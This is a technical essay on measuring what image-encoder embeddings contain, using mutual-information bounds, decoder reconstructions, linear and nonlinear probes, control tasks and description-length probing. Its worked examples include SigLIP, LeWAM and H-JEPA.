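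Contrastive estimators are steadier, but the largest estimate they can give is smaller. They score each image against its own embedding and those of the other images in a batch of $K$, much as retrieval does. Poole and colleagues prove that the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information and confirm that it can't exceed $\log K$. With a batch of 1,024, that limit is 10 bits. Poole and colleagues also describe an estimator with a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that raises the limit to $\log(K/\alpha)$ but increases the variance. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit rises by 6.6 bits.

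*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) analyses a newer contrastive method, InfoNCE-anchor. In very large batches, it behaves somewhere between the Donsker–Varadhan bound and a looser bound, depending on a setting. At any batch size, McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits how much mutual information such a method can certify.

Embeddings may still contain more than 40 or 50 bits. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating large amounts of information by subtracting one learned entropy estimate from another, but concede that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. An estimate of 2,000 bits may be close to the truth, but it depends on assumptions about the models and the population that the sample can't confirm. The limit hardly matters for a single attribute such as the colour of a collar, which involves only a bit or two.

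### Most of the bits concern fine detail

Even an exact count of the bits an embedding supplies would be a poor guide to whether the encoder encodes objects and their arrangement. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, Premkumar (2026) measured how much information a diffusion model has to supply at each stage of turning noise into images, using three datasets of small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet). The rate at which the model supplied information rose sharply in the last steps, when little noise was left and the model was filling in small-scale detail.

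Premkumar attributes this to the close correlation between neighbouring pixels. To draw a convincing texture, a model has to set each pixel precisely relative to its neighbours, which takes many bits. The information that connects a picture to its class label was only about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the total. He notes that the true values for images are unknown, so these figures depend on the trained networks.

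To find out at which noise levels the class matters, Premkumar paired the diffusion model with an encoder that received no class labels and produced two short codes for each image. The model could use the first code only at low noise levels and the second only at high ones. When the first code covered only the lowest tenth of the noise schedule, it showed no visible grouping by digit, while the second code separated the digits clearly. The first code gained information about the class as he extended its range.

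These experiments concern class labels and codes trained together with the diffusion model, not the embeddings of a frozen encoder. But the same imbalance should affect a frozen encoder's total, because mutual information doesn't depend on how large or visible a variation is. Suppose an image consists of one broad pattern with a standard deviation of 10 and 1,000 independent texture patterns, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Knowing the embedding reduces each standard deviation by 40 per cent.

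| Part of the image | Total bits | Bits up to $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| All 1,000 texture patterns | 737 | 0.46 |

An encoder that lost the broad pattern completely would still have 99.9 per cent of the original total bits. If we stop at $\gamma=0.1$, where noise hides almost all of the texture, the broad pattern supplies more than half of the bits.

This suggests reporting the information by noise level instead of as one total. The amount up to a given $\gamma$ is $I(z_\gamma;h)$, which comes from the area between the error curves up to that $\gamma$. This breakdown needs no labels, and two encoders with the same total may have very different amounts at each noise level.

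However, the amount of noise needed to hide a detail doesn't indicate how important the detail is. Moderate noise can hide the colour of a distant traffic light, which covers only a few pixels, while the exact brightness of a blank wall survives strong noise. When a particular detail matters, it is better to measure that attribute directly, as with the collar. This requires labels, so it misses attributes that nobody thought to label.

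### Reconstruction quality as an informal estimate

Instead of estimating bits, many researchers judge encoders by how well a decoder can rebuild the original. If we model a regression decoder's errors as independent Gaussian noise of the same size in every pixel, a lower squared error means a higher average log-likelihood, and therefore a higher variational lower bound on $I(x;h)$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, halving the squared error raises the bound by half a bit for each colour value, or about 75,000 bits in all, regardless of which objects became clearer.

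Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared encoders by training a new decoder for each one. Each decoder had four transformer blocks, followed by layers that enlarge the grid of patch vectors to a full image. They trained the decoders to minimise squared error on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Before decoding, they scaled every patch vector to the same length, which removed any information in the lengths.

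Their main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, produce similar outputs for altered versions of an image, and predict hidden parts of the image. The researchers used another model, either CLIP or a larger SigLIP2, to encode both the original image and its reconstruction, then measured how similar the two embeddings were. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 scored higher at all four image sizes, and the differences were statistically significant whichever model measured the similarity.

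They attribute the advantage to the additional training tasks, which is plausible because predicting hidden parts of an image rewards an encoder for keeping local detail. But SigLIP2 was also trained on text in many languages and SigLIP only on English, so the tasks weren't the only difference between them. The significance tests show that the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. A SigLIP2 model might also favour features that its own family preserves, although CLIP gave the same ranking.

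The researchers then extended the comparison to encoders such as DINOv2, SAM and several versions of CLIP. Encoders that take larger images generally gave better reconstructions, including SAM at 1,024 pixels a side and SigLIP2 at 512. The researchers conclude that training on image-based tasks also helps. But SAM's output contains about 3.1 million numbers, against 150,528 for a typical CLIP encoder, so the ranking could reflect output size as well as the training task. Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2 at the same resolution gives better evidence about the effect of training.

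The decoder's prior can also change how the encoders rank. Suppose encoder A stores an object's category, and encoder B stores the colours and their positions but not the category. Given A's embedding of a brown dog on grass, a decoder with a strong prior can produce a sharp picture of a white dog on a sofa. Given B's, it might produce a blurred brown shape on green. The picture from A may have higher CLIP similarity to the original, while the one from B would probably have lower squared error. With a weaker decoder that can't draw a convincing dog from a category alone, B might score better on both measures. CLIP similarity therefore doesn't rank encoders by how many bits they supply, even though the decoders were trained on squared error.

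Two colour experiments in the same paper show how a reconstruction can contain both encoded and inferred content. In the first, Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels of photographs before encoding them, and the reconstructions showed the swapped colours. The objects stayed the same, as in the earlier editing tests, so this is good evidence that SigLIP2 encodes colour.

In the second, they fitted a linear map from the features of grey photographs to those of their colour versions, then applied it to new grey photographs. The decoded pictures had convincing colours for things like grass, sky and skin, whose colours vary little. A grey photograph doesn't record the original hue, so the system must have inferred these colours from the content.

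Allakhverdov and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders may fail on features unlike those in the training data. One can check whether a ranking reflects the encoders by subtracting each encoder's floor and repeating the comparison with a larger decoder trained on different photographs. If the order changes, at least part of the original ranking came from the decoder.

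## Linear probes as a check on what the picture shows

A linear probe predicts one labelled attribute, such as the colour of a dog's collar, directly from the embedding $h$. Because it outputs only a label, it can't fill a gap with a plausible-looking collar. Comparing its prediction with the decoded image therefore helps to separate what the embedding contains from what the decoder added.

### Training and scoring a probe

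To train a probe, a researcher collects photographs with known labels, passes them through the frozen encoder, and fits a linear map from the embeddings to the labels. If the attribute is a category, the map gives each category a score $Wh+b$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If it is a number, such as the angle of a dog's head, the usual choice is ridge regression, which picks the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

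$$\sum_i (a_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, so the probe relies less on coincidences in its training data. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and then score the probe on new images.

The score for categories is usually accuracy, which needs a comparison with the most common answer. If 98 per cent of the dogs in a collection have a visible nose, a probe that always answers "nose" is 98 per cent accurate without using the embedding. The score for numbers is usually

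$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the attribute}}.$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On new images $R^2$ can also be negative, which means the probe did worse than predicting the average.

We can compare a probe's $R^2$ with the variance measurements from decoded samples. In the earlier example, the embedding accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in head angle, so no probe, linear or not, can have an $R^2$ above 0.64 on that population. Predicting the angle from a single sample from a perfect decoder would give 0.28, because a sample has twice the squared error of the conditional mean. Averaging the angle over nine samples would give 0.60. If a linear probe reaches 0.60 and the average of nine samples reaches 0.20, the decoder is not using all the information about head angle in the embedding.

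### Four combinations of probe and picture

Suppose we draw many samples from one embedding and train a probe to detect a particular detail. The detail may be stable or vary across the samples, and the probe may succeed or fail on new photographs.

| Probe | Detail in the samples | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Stable | The embedding encodes the detail, or the probe and decoder both infer it from context | Change only that detail in the photograph, or test on images that break the association |
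| Succeeds | Varies | The decoder doesn't use the information, or the embedding only makes one value more likely | Compare the probe's probabilities with the frequencies in the samples |
| Fails | Stable | The prior supplies the detail, or the embedding stores it in a nonlinear form | Decode other images' embeddings, then try a nonlinear probe |
| Fails | Varies | The decoder invents the detail, or neither tool can read it | Try a nonlinear probe and a larger decoder, and check both on an embedding known to contain the detail |

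The pictures alone would mislead us most when the probe succeeds but the samples vary. If a probe predicts the collar's colour correctly for 95 per cent of new dogs but the samples are red and blue in equal numbers, the colour is available in the embedding and the decoder has not used it. If the probe instead gives red a probability of 70 per cent and seven samples in ten are red, both results indicate that the embedding only partly determines the colour.

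If the probe fails but the image decoded from each embedding shows the collar that dog actually wore, the decoder must be using information that a linear map can't extract, like the two-number code in the earlier discussion of usable information.

### LeWAM and the misplaced boxes

A robot world model from NVIDIA shows how a probe can explain an odd detail in a picture. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, trained the model, LeWAM, to predict embeddings and robot actions. Its encoder turns each video frame into 384 numbers, and its training does not involve reconstructing pixels.

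The researchers added moving distractors to simulated tasks. In Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object, two large grey boxes wobble without affecting anything. In PushT, where a small disc pushes a T-shaped block, a dot follows a looping path and a bar slides along the top edge. After training, the researchers froze LeWAM, fitted ridge regressions to predict the positions of everything in the scene, and trained a convolutional decoder for inspection. They probed RecWAM, a model built on an autoencoder that had learned to reconstruct the frames, in the same way.

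| Task | Model | $R^2$ for robot and task object | $R^2$ for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | LeWAM | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Lift | RecWAM | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| PushT | LeWAM | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| PushT | RecWAM | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The distractors almost disappear in LeWAM's decoded PushT predictions, as we would expect from the probe. In Lift, a box is sometimes missing and sometimes appears in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced box.

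This is probably right, though "hallucination" covers two different things here. Every Lift frame contains the boxes, so the decoder can learn to draw them without the embedding, but it lacks their position. The size and movement of the distractors may explain why they vanish in one task and not in the other. If the decoder minimises pixel error, it draws something close to an average frame. A large box that wobbles around one spot shows up clearly in that average, while a small dot that travels across the table barely shows up.

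The probe also made definite but wrong guesses. Hegde and colleagues report negative values of $R^2$ as 0, including the 0.00 ± 0.05 on Lift. The squared error there was 1.20 times the variance of the positions, so the $R^2$ was really about −0.20. The correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.16, so even ideally rescaled predictions would account for less than 3 per cent of the variance. If the predictions were right on average, they must have varied about 60 per cent as much as the true positions to produce such a large error. The probe had presumably fitted coincidences in its training episodes. A decoder can do the same, so a box in the wrong place needn't come from the image prior alone.

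RecWAM's high scores show that the labels were sound and that a ridge regression can recover the boxes' positions when an embedding encodes them linearly. The researchers also fitted the regression to shuffled positions, and its $R^2$ was at or below zero for every model and task, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. Neither check rules out that LeWAM encodes the boxes' positions nonlinearly. The natural next step would be to train a small neural network on the same embeddings and test it on new episodes.

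In PushT, the decoder placed the T-shaped block consistently but blurred its rotation. The $R^2$ of 0.81 averages the score for the block's angle with the scores for the positions of the disc and the block, so the angle could score much lower than the rest. Scoring the angle separately would show whether the blur reflects the embedding. The probe should predict the sine and cosine of the angle, because a linear regression on degrees treats 359° and 1° as far apart.

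### Probes and decoders on the same embeddings in H-JEPA

*H-JEPA* provides a similar comparison with nonlinear probes. Its world model has several levels, each of which computes its embedding from the level below and predicts farther ahead. After training, the researchers froze the model and fitted a probe and a decoder to the same embeddings at each level. The probes are two-layer networks, scored by squared error divided by variance, which is $1-R^2$.

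In one simulated environment, a red agent moves through four rooms while a blue distractor drifts and occasionally jumps to a random place. Probes recovered the agent's position easily at every level, but the distractor's position became harder to recover at higher levels. In the decoded pictures, the distractor faded and the agent stayed visible. If poor training of the higher-level probes and decoders were the cause, the agent should have become harder to locate and see too. The two-layer probes also make it less likely that the higher levels merely stored the distractor's position in a nonlinear form, although these probes could still miss a more complex code.

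The researchers suggest that higher levels drop the distractor because its jumps make it unpredictable over long periods. Across their environments, the loss appeared where some things changed at least three times as fast as others. In three manipulation datasets, where that ratio was at most 1.6, the second level kept nearly everything the first did.

The evidence is weaker for a second environment, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The probe's error for the robot's body rose at higher levels, and its legs became less distinct in the pictures. However, 14 of the 27 numbers that describe the body are velocities, which a still picture can't show, so the probe's error and the pictures aren't fully comparable. The first level also receives the joint readings directly from the robot's sensors, so a successful probe there doesn't prove that the image encoder captured the legs.

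### Class accuracy and RCDM's samples

For photographs, Bordes and colleagues compared RCDM's samples with linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using four self-supervised encoders. The probes' accuracy ranged from 69.1 to 74.8 per cent at the backbone and from 61.2 to 64.9 per cent at the projector. The drop for each encoder was between 7.9 and 10.1 points, which fits the greater variation in samples from the projector.

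The probe results and the samples agree less closely than they appear to. The probes measured only the class, whereas much of the variation in the samples was in pose, size and background. Barlow Twins' wide projector hardly changed the samples, yet probe accuracy fell from 72.6 to 62.9 per cent. The projector may keep much of the class information but in a form that is harder to recover with a linear map. A nonlinear probe on both outputs would test this.

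The mixture of classes in samples from low-confidence photographs, described earlier, is a closer match because both methods concern the class. Bordes and colleagues judged those samples by eye. One could measure the mixture by running an image classifier on many samples per photograph, then check whether a class with a probe probability of 30 per cent appears in about 30 per cent of the samples.

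### Control tasks and selectivity

A nonlinear probe recovers more information from an embedding than a linear probe does, but it can also learn the task itself. With enough weights and examples, it can memorise which label goes with which input, even if the embedding has no structure that corresponds to the labels.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes for memorisation on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task by memorising each word's label, because most test words also appear in the training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus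 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its ability to memorise while barely reducing its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

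Simple probes also miss some real content. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0 per cent and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted both probes for selectivity, they scored 91.0 and 92.8. Part of the network's original advantage therefore came from its settings, but the remaining gap suggests that ELMo stores some grammatical information in a form that the simpler probe can't use.

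Photographs rarely repeat as words do, but frames from the same video can be nearly identical. If we gave each robot episode a random label and divided the frames at random between training and test sets, a probe could score almost perfectly by recognising the episode. If we instead put each whole episode in one set or the other, as in the LeWAM experiment, the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.

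Other researchers dispute whether control tasks measure the right thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for the control is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on a random control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank it worst of the probes tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings can't represent random labels. This objection seems fair, since an embedding that identifies the word also determines its random label. Selectivity can help reveal that a probe is able to memorise, but it doesn't measure how much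 the embedding encodes.

### Description-length probing

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the embeddings, but only the sender has the labels. In the method's online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, goes without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to compress the next block. With $\theta_i$ for the probe after block $i$, the total length in bits is

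$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1\mid\text{their embeddings}).$$

Suppose 1,000 dogs wear red or blue collars in equal numbers. Sending the colours without compression takes 1,000 bits. With one encoder's embeddings, the probe learns the colour from 50 dogs, after which each label takes 0.3 bits, so the total is $50+950\times0.3=335$ bits. If the probe needs 800 dogs with another encoder's embeddings, the total is $800+200\times0.3=860$ bits. The final accuracy is the same for both, but the colour is much easier to read from the first encoder's embeddings.

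The saving of 665 bits for the first encoder suggests that the embedding supplies at least about 0.67 bits per dog. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier bound from a classifier's log loss.

Voita and Titov tested the method on the part-of-speech task and its random control. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a network with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7). Describing the random labels nevertheless took about 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. On that layer, accuracy was higher for the random task in eight designs, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

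Their second test compared trained and untrained language models. Accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8 per cent for a trained layer and 95.7 per cent for an untrained one, a small gap given that the untrained network had learned nothing about context. Encoding the labels took about 53 per cent more bits with the untrained model. Untrained image encoders also retain a good deal of information about the photograph, so description length may likewise show differences that accuracy hides.

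### Attributes that occur together

Neither selectivity nor description length shows whether a probe relies on an encoded detail or on context that predicts it. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of terriers and retrievers. Ninety per cent of the terriers and 10 per cent of the retrievers wear red collars, and the rest wear blue. A probe can predict collar colour with 90 per cent accuracy from an embedding that stores only the breed. It will also learn quickly, so its description length will be short.

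*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The collars are a counterexample. If each photograph were given a random label, the probe would get 50 per cent of new dogs right, so its selectivity would be 40 points for a colour that the encoder never stored.

A better test uses photographs in which half the dogs of each breed wear a red collar. The table also includes a control in which we shuffle the colour labels among dogs of the same breed and train a new probe on them. Breed still predicts the shuffled label, but the collar's actual colour no longer improves the prediction.

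| What the embedding stores | Ordinary photographs | Colours balanced within breeds | Labels shuffled within breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed only | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Colour only, wrong in a random 10% of images | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Breed and colour | 100% | 100% | 90% |

On the balanced photographs, the probe's accuracy on the breed-only encoder's embeddings falls to chance. A decoder given those embeddings relies on the same association between breed and collar color as the probe, so if both were trained on similar images, their agreement is weak evidence that the embeddings encode collar color. Decoding embeddings of terriers in blue collars would reveal that the decoder is guessing the color from the breed.

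A probe's accuracy can fall on the balanced photographs even when the embedding encodes the colour. If the embedding encodes the breed strongly and the colour faintly, a probe trained on ordinary photographs may rely mostly on the breed. Training a new probe on balanced photographs removes that shortcut. If the new probe still performs at chance, a linear probe can't recover the colour from the embedding.

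The shuffled control needs no new photographs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of it on language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position lowered the score by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell for all 50 probes, so their predictions depended on more than position.

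In the collar example, the drop from real to shuffled labels is 0 points for the breed-only encoder, 14 for the unreliable colour encoder and 10 for the one that stores both. The drop shows whether the probe reads anything beyond the breed, but we can't use it to rank the encoders, because an encoder that also stores the breed does better on the shuffled labels.

### Unlabelled details and unused information

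A probe can test only an attribute that somebody has labelled, which is the main argument Bordes and colleagues give for decoding. The two methods can be used in sequence. If decoded samples suggest that an encoder keeps the direction of the light, a researcher could label that direction in new photographs and train a probe to predict it. The probe's score would then test an impression formed from a few pictures.

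A successful probe also doesn't show that any system uses the information. RecWAM's embedding contains the positions of the distractor boxes, but its robot controller may ignore them. To find out, one could remove what the probe reads and see whether the robot's actions change. For a probe with weights $w$, the edited embedding is

$$h' = h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe's output is then the same for every image. Other directions in the embedding may still contain the position, so the researcher should check by training a new probe on $h'$. The edit can also damage other attributes that share the direction, and that damage might cause a change in the robot's actions.

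Sometimes the design of a system shows that it uses everything in the embedding. The planner in *H-JEPA* chooses actions by the distance between a predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, so a distractor that affects the embedding also affects the distance. In the four-room environment, the researchers let only the lower level of a two-level model plan. The success rate was 9.3 per cent when they measured distance to the goal in the lower level's embedding, and 38.7 per cent when they measured it in the upper level's, where the distractor is harder to recover. The predictions and planner settings were the same in both cases. The distractor may well have been misleading the planner, but the two embeddings also differ in other ways. Removing only the distractor's position from the lower level's embedding would show how much of the improvement that position explains.
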